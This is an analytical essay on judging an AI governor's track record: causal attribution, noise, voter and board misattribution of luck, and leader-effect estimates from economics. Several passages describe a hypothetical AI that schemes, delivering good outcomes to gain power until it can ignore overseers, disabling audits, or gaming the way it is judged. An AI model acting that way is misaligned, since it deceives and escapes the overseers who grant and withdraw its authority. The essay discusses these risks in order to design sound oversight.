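# Attributing policy outcomes to an AI governor when judging its track record

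## What must be known to grade an AI that governs?

In the study of government, attribution means separating what a leader or policy caused from what would have happened anyway. Economists try to do this when they ask whether a president deserves credit for a boom, and political scientists when they ask whether voters reward the right people, with most of the tools coming from statistics. The same problem arises for an *AI governor*, an AI system that in practice makes the decisions of a government or of one of its functions, whether or not a human signs them. Its *track record* consists of its decisions and the outcomes during its time in authority. Some proposals would use that record to decide how much authority the system receives next.

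Suppose a country hands its economic policy to an AI. Over the next six years its economy grows by 5 percent a year, while similar countries grow by 3 percent. By the end, its economy is about 12 percent larger than it would have been if it had grown at 3 percent a year. How much of that difference did the AI cause?

This case is hypothetical, because no AI yet holds this kind of authority over a country. Albania did give an AI system the title of minister in 2025. Evidence on how to grade an AI governor therefore has to come from human leaders, whose effect on growth economists have tried to estimate; from central banks and investment funds, which have long and well-measured records; and from simulations.

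### Staged handover

The question matters most under *staged handover*, in which an AI starts with little authority and gains more as its record justifies it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes something like this in the constitution it wrote for them. The company expects people to give AI more autonomy step by step as trust grows. It reasons that people usually trust someone's judgment to the extent that they know that person's intentions and abilities, whether from direct checks, past performance, or both. The idea is also common in business software. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on permissions for AI agents, notes that practitioner and governance frameworks commonly expand autonomy after demonstrated performance.

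*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. For example, a finance minister who signs every budget the AI drafts is an approver, while one who only reads about the budget afterwards is an observer.

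Moving from one stage to the next is harder, because someone must decide what evidence is enough. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an unusually exact rule for an AI assistant that works for a single professional. The assistant first only observes, then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then produces work that a human approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, promotion requires that the share of recent outputs a human had to correct be below both a fixed threshold and its own level three evaluation periods earlier. If a validated quality score exists, enough outputs must also pass it. A human must authorize each promotion, but the system withdraws autonomy automatically when quality falls. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may mean either that the assistant is competent or that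 the reviewer has stopped checking.

Staged handover works in an office, so far as it does, because a professional can read a draft letter and tell whether it is right. Nobody can judge a growth rate that way, because a country produces only one figure a year, and 5 percent can be graded only against an estimate of what growth would have been otherwise. Staged handover for a government therefore also requires estimating how much of the outcome the AI caused.

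Adding safeguards to the ladder does not remove this need. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats authority as a reversible state that current evidence must keep justifying, rather than something that only rises as an agent matures. That is a sensible change, but it means the estimate is needed for withdrawing authority as well as granting it. A country that overlooks the role of luck in a record gives the AI too much authority after good luck, or takes authority away from a good governor after bad luck.

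### Decisions and trust

Even a perfect estimate of an AI governor's effect on outcomes would answer only part of what a country needs to know before handing over more control. A draft essay, *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes two kinds of handoff that people tend to confuse. *Decision handoff* means letting AI systems make decisions on their own, or nearly so because the humans in the loop approve whatever the AI recommends. *Trust handoff* means putting AI systems in a position where they could do serious harm if they chose to, and relying on them not to. The essay illustrates decision handoff with a child king who leaves the running of the kingdom to his vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

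Six years of high growth bear mainly on whether an AI governor is competent, and therefore on whether to hand decisions over to it. They bear much less on whether it is trustworthy. Under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how likely each makes that evidence. A competent AI would often produce six good years and an incompetent one seldom would, so the record shifts the odds on competence. But an AI that is waiting until it has enough power to ignore its overseers has as much reason to deliver growth as a trustworthy one, because growth gets it more authority. The good record is about equally likely in either case, so the ratio is close to one and the odds on trustworthiness hardly change.

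An AI governor's conduct can reveal more about its trustworthiness than policy outcomes can. An attempt to disable an audit would count heavily against it, regardless of economic growth that year. Evidence of trustworthiness therefore has to come largely from outside the outcomes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* makes a similar distinction for software agents: a record of accuracy or task success may support a decision about reliability, but a claim about security also needs something like an independent audit or an evaluation that the agent cannot run on itself.

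Grading an AI governor also requires knowing what it is competent at and what ends it pursues. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that safe deference requires systems that are not scheming and that also do good work on open-ended tasks where humans cannot check the output and feedback is poor. Success at producing growth, which is comparatively easy to measure, is weak evidence that an AI can decide well which risks a country should accept for future generations. *Types of Handoff to AIs* makes a related point with the example of a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. The candidate may be honest and obedient but have a different attitude to risk, and so lead the organization in a direction the board never wanted.

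One commenter on that essay objected that trust handoff is hard to define, since all the employees of a company could destroy it if they acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight exists and how well the checks are designed. The objection has some force, and it matters for grading. If officials could veto the AI's budgets for six years, its record covers only how it governed under that veto. Removing the veto would widen the AI's authority, and it would have no record under the new arrangement.

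The two kinds of handoff can't be fully separated in the evidence either, because a country that judges competence by growth statistics is already trusting whoever produces them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could accept a far more capable authority on its results without following its reasoning. He argues that they could only if they can compare those results with a credible counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different governor or policy. He sees two obstacles. The AI's interventions may change the economy so much that the comparison becomes extremely difficult, and a system with superior models can anticipate and shape the measures its overseers use.

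### The effect and the alternative

Statisticians define a causal effect as a difference between two outcomes for the same unit over the same period. For the invented country, write *Y*(AI) for average growth over the six years with the AI in charge and *Y*(other) for average growth over those same years with somebody else in charge. The effect of the AI is

*Y*(AI) − *Y*(other).

The first term is 5 percent. No data set contains the second, because the other government never held office in those years. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) stresses that the limit is logical and not merely statistical, so better instruments or finer data would not reveal the missing outcome. Researchers can only estimate it from comparable cases that did not receive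 the treatment.

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, describes what an exception would look like. If identical twins differed only in whether they received the treatment, the difference between their outcomes would be the individual effect. Applying this comparison to an AI governor would require a second copy of the country, so it does not help that the AI is easy to copy.

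The 3 percent growth of similar countries stands in for the growth the country would have had without the AI, and it can mislead even when the countries are well matched. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* lists no interference among the conditions for a well-defined effect, meaning that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Suppose all the countries would have grown by 4 percent without the AI, and the AI cuts company taxes and draws factories from the neighbouring countries. Its own country now grows by 5 percent and the neighbours by 3. The gap is 2 percentage points, but only 1 of them is growth the country gained, and the other is growth the neighbours lost.

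"Somebody else" could also mean several different alternatives. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review that treats the subject as a problem of missing data, quotes the statistician Donald Rubin's dictum "no causation without manipulation". In this framework, a cause is something that one could have assigned differently. Anyone measuring the AI's effect therefore has to specify who or what could have governed the country instead. The grades below are for the same six years, with invented figures for the missing outcomes.

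| Alternative to the AI | Growth it would have produced | Effect of the AI, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| The previous government | 4.0% | +1.0 |
| An average replacement | 3.5% | +1.5 |
| Another AI system | 5.2% | −0.2 |
| The best policy possible | 6.0% | −1.0 |

All four grades are correct, but each suits a different decision, and none equals the 2-point gap that newspapers would report. A country deciding whether it did well to appoint the AI needs the first row, or the second if the previous government was leaving anyway. If a rival system is on offer, the country needs the comparison between the two AIs. The comparison with the best possible policy measures how much room for improvement remained. Nobody could have appointed that policy, so a governor can fall well short of it and still be the best one available.

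When an AI is handed power in stages, it should also be compared with whoever would otherwise run the next function. If that function is the health service, six years of economic policy are only indirect evidence for the comparison. Weber and Taneja grant autonomy skill by skill, which avoids judging the AI in one function by its record in another, but means that it starts every new function without a record.

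### Sources of error

Once the alternative is fixed, the visible gap can still differ from the true effect for several reasons. *Noise* is year-to-year variation that the governor did not cause, as when a good harvest raises output one year and a poor one lowers it the next. A *shock* is an identifiable event outside the governor's control, such as a doubling of the oil price in a country that exports oil. *Inherited conditions* are what the governor found on taking office, such as a port that opens in the AI's first year after its predecessor spent ten years building it. *Lags* are delays between decisions and their results, so an AI that cuts road maintenance can show a better budget now and leave the broken bridges to its successor. *Selection* is bias from how a country came to have an AI governor or came to anyone's attention. For example, a government may turn to the AI at the bottom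 of a recession, when the economy would have recovered under anyone. *Shared responsibility* means that several parties produce one result, as when the AI drafts a tax reform, parliament rewrites half of it and local officials decide how strictly to enforce it.

These problems distort the estimate in different ways. *Bias* is the amount by which a method would miss the truth on average if one could rerun the six years many times. *Variance* measures how widely the answers from those reruns would scatter. Noise mostly adds variance, while selection and inherited conditions mostly add bias. A longer record does not remove bias by itself. If the comparison countries would always have grown more slowly, sixty years of data would give a precise but wrong estimate. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so reducing one at the expense of the other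 can be worthwhile. Comparing the country with its closest neighbour may keep bias low, but one bad year in that neighbour can distort the result. Averaging over fifty less similar countries reduces variance but can add bias.

The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, and gives the typical size of an error due to chance. Suppose that the yearly gap between the country and the others has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies) of 3 points, and that the years are independent. The standard error of a six-year average is then 3 divided by the square root of 6, or about 1.2 points, and the usual 95 percent range around the observed gap of 2 runs from −0.4 to 4.4. That range includes both no contribution from the AI and a contribution of 4 points a year. Reports on AI systems often omit the standard error even when it would be easy to compute. In a small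 pilot, Weber and Taneja found that their assistant's average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when requests moved to a new topic, but they gave no confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. With a standard error of 1.2 points, the observed gap must exceed about 2.4 points to pass the conventional test. An AI that adds 2 points a year would pass only about 37 percent of the time, and one that adds 1 point about 13 percent, whereas researchers usually plan their studies for 80 percent. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that the AI contributed nothing. Passing can also mislead, because an AI that adds 1 point can pass only when the observed gap is more than twice its real effect.

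A government could choose a looser rule and widen the AI's authority after any six-year gap of 2 points or more. An AI that truly adds 2 points would then pass half the time, and one that adds nothing would pass about 5 percent of the time. If twenty countries each appointed an AI governor that adds nothing, on average one of them would see a record like the one in the invented case.

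## Do voters and company boards tell skill from luck?

The error rates just given apply when evaluators compare a country's growth with that of similar countries and know how noisy the comparison is. Most voters do neither, and instead decide whether to keep a government based on how things have gone, which political scientists call *retrospective voting*. If that worked well enough, citizens or ministers could judge an AI governor's results without statistics. Researchers can test how well it works in elections and executive pay, because they can observe some kinds of luck, such as the price of oil, and check whether leaders get credit for it.

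### Credit for the price of oil

A US state governor has almost no influence over the world oil price or the national business cycle, so a voter judging the governor's skill should ignore both. Wolfers (2002), in *Are Voters Rational?*, found that voters do part of this by comparing their state's economy with the national one, which spares governors most of the blame for a national recession. But voters in oil-producing states tend to re-elect their governors when the oil price rises and remove them when it falls. In states whose economies move strongly with the national cycle, voters re-elect governors during national booms and vote them out during recessions.

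The second pattern shows how a sensible comparison can fail. Suppose a boom raises national growth from 2 to 4 percent, and growth in a state full of car factories from 2 to 6 percent. A voter who subtracts the national figure credits the governor with 2 points of growth, all of which came from the state's mix of industries. The same error would occur with the invented country in the previous section if it exported oil and the comparison countries did not. To correct for this, voters would have to estimate how strongly each place reacts to a shock, which few could do in their heads.

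In *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, Ebeid and Rodden hypothesize that voters understand how weather, commodity prices and federal policy can drive a state's economic figures. If so, the economy should affect a governor's vote only where state policy could plausibly have affected the economy. This predicts a weak link between the economy and the governor's vote in oil states, where Wolfers found a clear one.

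Company boards ought to do better than voters, since they are small, professional and well informed. Under the standard theory of executive pay, they should also filter out observable luck, because paying for it does nothing to encourage effort. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether they do, using several measures of luck, which they defined as observable shocks to a company's performance beyond the chief executive's control. They found that pay responds as much to a "lucky dollar" as to any other dollar. Their explanation is that some chief executives have gained control of the process that sets their pay. In an earlier version of the study, *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?* (2000), they reported that better-governed companies pay less for luck.

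Davis and Hausman, in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded for Luck?*, found a similar pattern in the energy industry. Executives' pay rises with the oil price, especially at companies with more insiders on the board, and it rises more when oil goes up than it falls when oil goes down. They note that some models can reconcile pay for luck with boards that serve their shareholders. For instance, a company may have to pay more to keep its executives when high oil prices lead rivals to bid for them. But the asymmetry and the role of insiders suggest that some boards can recognize luck and do so mainly when it is bad. An AI governor that compiles the economic statistics and drafts the report explaining them would be in much the same position as an insider on the board.

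### Relief and prevention

Misplaced credit can also change how a leader governs. Using US data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They conclude that this voting pattern leads the government to spend too little on preparedness.

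Voters may care more about prevention than these results imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief drawing on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, since people may tell pollsters they favour flood defences but give nobody credit when the defences work and there is no flood in the news.

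If voters decided how much authority an AI governor received, a dollar spent on relief would earn it more authority than a dollar spent on prevention. A system good at predicting how it will be judged would probably discover this and could govern worse as a result.

### The shark and football disputes

Governments can prepare for floods and diversify an economy away from oil, so voters who hold them partly responsible for the effects of floods and oil price changes are not clearly mistaken. Researchers therefore looked for events that no government could influence, but the two best-known results are both disputed.

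Sharks killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) defend their earlier claim that the attacks reduced his vote by about 3 percentage points in the four Jersey Shore counties. They had compared those counties with the rest of the state, adjusting for Wilson's 1912 vote and for strong party machines in some counties.

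Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, the president's party did 0.5 points worse in a county that had suffered an attack, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. They then reanalysed the 1916 county data in 396 ways they considered defensible. The estimated loss was smaller than the original estimate in 91 percent of these analyses and statistically insignificant in 74 percent. As a placebo test, they repeated the comparison of coastal and inland counties in 593 state elections with no recent attack. The gap was as large as New Jersey's in 32 percent of these elections and statistically significant in 27 percent. A sound test should find a significant gap in only about 5 percent.

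Achen and Bartels answer that they never claimed sharks sway elections in general. The 1916 attacks left resorts three-quarters empty in high season, and people explicitly blamed the president. Neither happens after a typical attack. They also argue that many of the 396 analyses ignore history, for example by counting Hudson County's docks as beach. Their own alternative models, which control for immigrant and urban populations, give losses of 2.8 to 3.7 points.

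Achen and Bartels make the stronger case about New Jersey politics, but they have more trouble answering the placebo tests. They reply that coastal counties have always differed from inland ones for many reasons. That is true, but it also makes a 3-point drop in one election weak evidence that shark attacks changed votes. Local knowledge can rule out some other causes, but not those nobody recorded. Anyone judging an AI governor faces the same difficulty when its country starts to outperform its neighbours.

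College football seemed to offer a cleaner case. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, found that a win by the local team in the ten days before an election raised the incumbent's vote share by 1.61 percentage points. The working-paper version, *Do Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Decisions?*, describes the design, which covers 62 teams and county election results from 1964 to 2006 and uses betting odds to separate surprising game results from expected ones. Games played after the election had no effect, as one would expect.

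Fowler and Montagnes, in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, accept that the original study was well designed but think its football result was a fluke. If football affected votes, the effect should be stronger in the team's home county and where people care more about the sport, and professional football should have an effect too. They found none of this. Graham, Huber and colleagues (2023), two of whom worked on the original study, then added new data in *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior* and reported that the study replicates well in some respects and poorly in others. Fowler and Montagnes replied that in the new data alone, most of the estimates go in the opposite direction from the original finding.

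In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, Graham and colleagues concede that the original finding was overstated but maintain that data from outside the original sample strengthen it. Their case depends partly on counting the early 1980s as new data, but Fowler and Montagnes point out that the team's own analysis plan had listed those years as part of the original sample. Evidence from Ireland also favours the sceptics. In *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, Müller and Kneafsey (2021) matched general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019 with results in Gaelic football and hurling, the country's most popular sports, and found no effect on incumbents.

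Voters probably give governments little or no credit for events that plainly have nothing to do with them, such as a football win. Luck that looks like performance is a more serious problem for grading a governor. An oil boom, for example, brings jobs and higher wages, which a good governor would also produce.

### Outcome bias

People might judge better if they looked at the decisions themselves. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people can do this without being influenced by the result. In the first of five studies, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The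 students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

The physician knew the same things in both versions, and the students had instructions to rate the quality of the thinking. Even so, they rated the decision that turned out well higher in 44 percent of the matched pairs, and the one that turned out badly higher in 9 percent. They rated the two equally in the rest, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

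Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The bias was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations of the ratings, and it was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count. Telling an AI governor's overseers to disregard luck would therefore probably not eliminate the bias.

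Across their five studies, Baron and Hershey also found that good outcomes made people rate the decision maker as more competent or made them more willing to let that person decide for them, and staged handover depends on those judgements.

### The case for judging by results

Baron and Hershey think that outcomes are sometimes relevant. Their students knew everything the physician knew, but citizens rarely know what their leaders knew. When evaluators lack that information, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey add that such evidence matters especially when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

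Economists and political theorists argue that voters who cannot see what a leader does can still keep the leader when results reach some threshold and replace the leader otherwise. This gives the leader a reason to work hard and makes good leaders more likely to stay. Under the looser rule from the previous section, which requires a lead of 2 points a year over six years, a governor that adds nothing passes about 5 percent of the time, and one that adds 1 point passes about 21 percent of the time. Effort that adds 1 point of growth therefore raises the chance of promotion by about 16 percentage points, and a governor will make that effort if it values promotion more than about six times as much as avoiding the effort.

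If there is also an oil boom worth 1 point a year, which the governor foresees but voters fail to discount, a governor that adds nothing passes 21 percent of the time and one that adds 1 point passes 50 percent. The reward for effort is therefore 29 percentage points, up from 16 without the boom. But the better governor is now only about 2.4 times as likely to pass as the other, compared with 4 times without the boom. This fits Fowler and Montagnes's conclusion from theoretical work on elections that irrational voting makes it harder to select good leaders but has ambiguous effects on their incentives.

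Some responses to bad luck may be rational. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that events outside a leader's control can change what voters learn. After a hurricane, for example, voters can see whether the levees were sound and whether the emergency services had a plan. A president who was likely to win anyway has more to lose than to gain from such a test, so popular incumbents could lose votes after hurricanes, on average, even if every voter reasoned perfectly. Voters' treatment of the oil-state governors is harder to defend this way, though a boom does let voters see how a governor spends a windfall.

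The argument about incentives assumes that the leader wants to stay in office and would otherwise do something worse for the public, such as make little effort or do favours for friends. That describes many politicians but may not describe an AI. If an AI has no interest in authority, the promise of more authority will not affect how it governs, and good government will depend on its training. If it values authority as a means to some other end, the promise will work only while it needs the voters' approval. Presidents in their final term pose a mild version of this problem. For an AI that gains power in stages, the incentive ends once nobody can take the power back.

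Selection for competence requires only that an AI's ability carry over to its next term and that no other model replace it before then. The AI doesn't have to want anything. Judging by results does little to select for good motives, as the previous section explained.

Unaided judgement is therefore safer for removing an AI governor than for promoting one. If growth fell 8 points a year behind that of similar countries, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and people could see that without statistics. Voters might sometimes dismiss a good AI after a bad shock, but they could appoint it again later. An undeserved promotion may be impossible to reverse, and voters and boards tend to misread records such as a 2-point lead during a boom. A country could reasonably let its citizens dismiss an AI governor on results alone, but require a comparison by people independent of the AI before giving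 it more authority.

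## How much do outcomes depend on who governs?

A 2-point lead in growth means little until one knows how much leaders usually differ. The lead would almost certainly be luck if replacing one leader with another rarely changed growth by more than a few tenths of a point a year, but it could easily be the governor's own work if such a change often made a 5-point difference. A *leader effect* is the part of an outcome due to who governs, measured against a stated alternative. Researchers have estimated the spread of these effects among human leaders in several ways, and their estimates for economic growth are similar.

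### Deaths in office

Comparing growth under different leaders is not enough to show how much leaders affect growth, because growth also affects who holds office. Jones (2008) points out in *National Leadership and Economic Growth* that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that US presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. The same selection bias arises when a country appoints an AI governor at the bottom of a recession.

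Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of a heart attack has little to do with the state of the economy, so the change of leader is close to random. They found 57 such deaths since the Second World War. They tested whether growth changed more from shortly before each death to shortly after it than it did in periods when the leader stayed the same.

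The test is whether growth changes by unusually large amounts after leaders die, in either direction. The average change could be zero even if leaders mattered a great deal, because good leaders follow bad ones about as often as the reverse. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. That one change could be a coincidence, but across all 57 deaths growth shifted by more than chance would explain. Jones reports that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

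This estimate assumes that each leader's quality is independent of the predecessor's. If so, the difference between two successive leaders has a standard deviation of 1.5 times the square root of 2, or about 2.1 points. A change of leader can therefore easily produce a lead of 2 points a year.

A sudden death may also disrupt a government, and the method could count that disruption as a difference between leaders. Jones and Olken tried to limit this problem by leaving out the first year or two after a death. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, are still concerned because later research found that growth averages 0.2 points a year lower in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. Random replacements should be no worse than their predecessors on average, so some disruption probably remains, though its effect is small compared with a spread of 1.5 points.

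Jones and Olken found that leaders affected growth most in autocracies, especially those without political parties or a legislature. In democracies, they could not rule out that leaders have no effect on growth. Jones's explanation is that leaders matter when little constrains them. More recent work suggests that weak constraints also lower average growth. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) reports that between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies and 2.3 percent in autocracies with working institutions, but only 1.4 percent in autocracies where one person or a small elite held power.

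An AI governor resembles a constrained leader if officials can veto its budgets, so its effect on growth is probably small at first. That effect, good or bad, would increase as the country removed such checks.

### Shuffling terms of office

Few mayors or company bosses die in office, so researchers need another method for them. Berry and Fowler devised a test that uses every leader and needs only the dates of their terms. For national leaders and growth it works as follows:

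1. Calculate average growth under each leader, and then the share of all the variation in growth that these averages account for. Statisticians call this share *r*².
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping every term whole and the same length.
3. Calculate *r*² again, as if the leaders had served in the shuffled order.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the shuffled *r*² is higher than the real one. If this seldom happens, growth changes when leaders change more than luck would explain.

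The shuffling is necessary because *r*² can be high even when leaders have no effect. When Berry and Fowler assigned US mayors to the wrong years, the mayors still seemed to account for 61 percent of the variation in local employment growth. The real terms also accounted for 61 percent, so the test found no sign that mayors affect employment. The shuffled figure is high because some cities grow faster than others for decades and booms last several years, which makes the years within almost any block in one city similar. Shuffling whole terms rather than single years keeps these runs of good and bad years intact.

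Suppose a country's economy grows by 5, 5 and 2 percent over three years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. In the real order, each leader's average matches growth in every year they served. If B had served first and A for the last two years, A's average would be 3.5 percent, which matches neither year. If A and B had each served two years out of four, swapping their order would not change the fit, so the test is informative only when terms differ in length. It would provide no information about a series of AI governors that each served the same fixed term.

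For national leaders between 1876 and 2010, the real *r*² was 0.275 and the shuffled average was 0.244. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produced a higher *r*² than the real order. Berry and Fowler ran the test on simulated data with known leader effects to work out how large an effect this gap implies. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average raises annual growth by about 1.5 points, nearly identical to Jones and Olken's figure.

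They also describe leaders as explaining 24 percent of the variation in growth, but that figure compares standard deviations. Yearly growth within a country has a standard deviation of 6.0 points, and 24 percent of that is about 1.5. Leaders explain less than a tenth of the variance, which is the more usual measure.

Their results also differ by type of government. In countries that were always autocracies, a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 2 points a year, though the evidence falls just short of the conventional standard. In countries that moved between autocracy and democracy, the figure is 1.5 points, and the evidence is stronger. In countries that were always democracies, they found no effect. They suggest that elections may reliably select capable leaders, who perform similarly. If so, leadership could matter a great deal in democracies without the test detecting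 it.

### Which outcomes leaders affect

Berry and Fowler ran the same test on other kinds of leader and other outcomes.

| Leaders | Clear evidence of an effect | Weak or no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Economic growth | Growth in countries that were always democracies |
| US state governors | State revenue, federal aid, property crime | Income, employment, spending, violent crime |
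| US mayors | None | Income, employment, city jobs and pay, crime |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | Eight other measures, including return on assets |
| Sports coaches | Wins, in all six competitions studied | Points scored in professional football, runs scored in baseball |

The study found almost no evidence that chief executives affect the nine outcomes it tested. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 37 percent of the time. As with elections, this may be because companies hire well enough that most of their chief executives perform about equally. The results for mayors are harder to interpret because the test has less power to detect an effect for them than for most of the other groups.

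State governors are the most useful case for deciding what to grade an AI on. They affect how much revenue a state raises, and apparently how much crime it has, but there is little sign that they affect how prosperous it is. The evidence for revenue is very strong. The results for federal aid and property crime could more easily be due to chance, since each only just passes the conventional threshold for statistical significance and Berry and Fowler tested seven outcomes. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed the results, so the effects seem to come from individual governors rather than their parties.

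Evaluators could therefore attribute public finance outcomes to an AI that ran a US state, but they might learn almost nothing about it from the state's income and employment. The outcomes that are easiest to attribute are often the least informative about whether a leader governs well. Governors control state revenue almost directly, so one who doubles taxes has a large and obvious effect on it, but this does not show whether the state is better off. Jones and Olken likewise found that national leaders affect policy, particularly monetary policy. Property crime may be a better compromise, because residents care about it directly and governors seem to have some influence over it.

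In sport, the effects attributed to coaches and managers closely follow what they control. Baseball managers affect the runs their team allows more than the runs it scores, perhaps because deciding when to replace a tired pitcher requires more judgement than setting the batting order. Professional football coaches differ greatly in how many penalties their own teams commit, but have little effect on their opponents' penalties. Evaluators could check their method by testing whether an AI governor appears to improve something it had no power over. If it does, they should suspect the method.

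They should also choose the outcomes before the AI takes office, so that nobody can pick out a lucky one afterwards.

### Grading one leader

Berry and Fowler's test shows whether leaders differ, but not which of them are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, took up that harder question, adapting a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers add to test scores. They start by subtracting the average growth of a country's region in the same year, which removes global trends and regional booms. They then treat what remains as a sum of three parts:

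growth = leader effect + country effect + noise

The country effect covers lasting influences such as geography and institutions. The method depends on how widely each part varies around zero. In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings set the standard deviation at 1.5 points for leader effects, 1 point for country effects and 5 points for yearly noise. Their estimates from real data on about 1,100 leaders are similar, at 1.33 for leader effects, 0.65 for country effects and 4.58 for noise.

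The simulations used real leaders' terms of office but invented growth figures, so the true effect of every leader was known. A leader's average growth in office typically missed that effect by 3.22 points (root mean squared error). Assuming that all leaders were equal was more accurate, with an error of 1.50 points. A leader whose average growth was 1 point higher than another's had a true effect that was only 0.18 points higher on average.

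This happens because terms are short and growth is noisy. Averaged over six years, noise with a standard deviation of 5 points still leaves an error of about 2 points, which is more than the whole spread of leader effects.

The remedy is *shrinkage*, which means pulling an estimate towards the average in proportion to how noisy it is. Easterly and Pennings estimate a leader's effect as

*w* × (average growth under the leader − *k* × average growth under the country's other leaders),

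where both averages are relative to the region. The deduction *k* removes the country effect as far as the data allow, and the weight *w* determines how much of the remaining lead to credit to the leader. Write *L*, *C* and *N* for the standard deviations of leader effects, country effects and noise, and *T* for the leader's years in office. Suppose that *n* other leaders governed the country for *M* years between them. The values that minimize the expected squared error are

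*k* = *C*² / (*C*² + *N*²/*M* + *L*²/*n*)

*w* = *L*² / (*L*² + *C*²(1 − *k*) + *N*²/*T*).

Both are ratios of signal to signal plus noise. The weight approaches 1 when leaders differ greatly and terms are long, and 0 when noise dominates. In the simulations, the weight averaged 0.28 and the typical error fell to 1.28 points. That is less than half the error from using average growth, but only slightly less than the error from assuming that all leaders are equal, even though the method used the correct standard deviations.

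Subtracting a country's own long-run growth rate understates a leader's effect, because that rate includes the leader's own years in office. Robert Mugabe governed Zimbabwe for about two-thirds of the years in the data, so subtracting the country's average would remove about two-thirds of his contribution, good or bad.

If the three parts follow normal distributions, the true effect has a 95 percent chance of lying within 1.96 × *L* × √(1 − *w*) of the estimate. Easterly and Pennings count a leader as standing out when this range excludes zero. Of 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete growth data, only 44 stood out, 26 for the better and 18 for the worse. Leaders may still differ more than this suggests, because yearly noise makes their effects hard to detect. If that noise had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 5, about 40 percent would stand out.

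Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from 1966 to 1980, ranks first. Income per head grew by 9.6 percent a year under him, and the method attributes 3.25 percentage points of that to him. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, does not stand out, because Chinese growth is very noisy and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Twelve of the 44 leaders are not among the hundred best or hundred worst by average growth.

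Raoul Cédras, who led a coup in Haiti in 1991, ranks last. Foreign governments responded to the coup with sanctions that crippled the economy, so his estimated effect includes other countries' reactions to him as well as his economic policy. An AI's estimated effect would similarly include the loss of any investment that left the country because investors distrusted government by AI.

Easterly and Pennings partly disagree with the other studies' findings on democracies. They estimate that leader effects have a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, and they cannot rule out that the two are equal. Growth is also much noisier in autocracies (5.0 points against 2.6), so even though autocrats may matter more for growth, it is harder to tell which of them are good at producing it.

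The journal version, Easterly and Pennings's *Leader value added* (2025), uses a different kind of interval, designed to be reliable across leaders as a group even if their effects are not normally distributed. It also states explicitly that the method compares leaders with their compatriots. It still concludes that relatively few leaders stand out and that average growth in office is "mostly useless" for judging them. The 2020 version found autocrats no more likely to stand out than democrats, but the 2025 version weakens this to "not much more likely".

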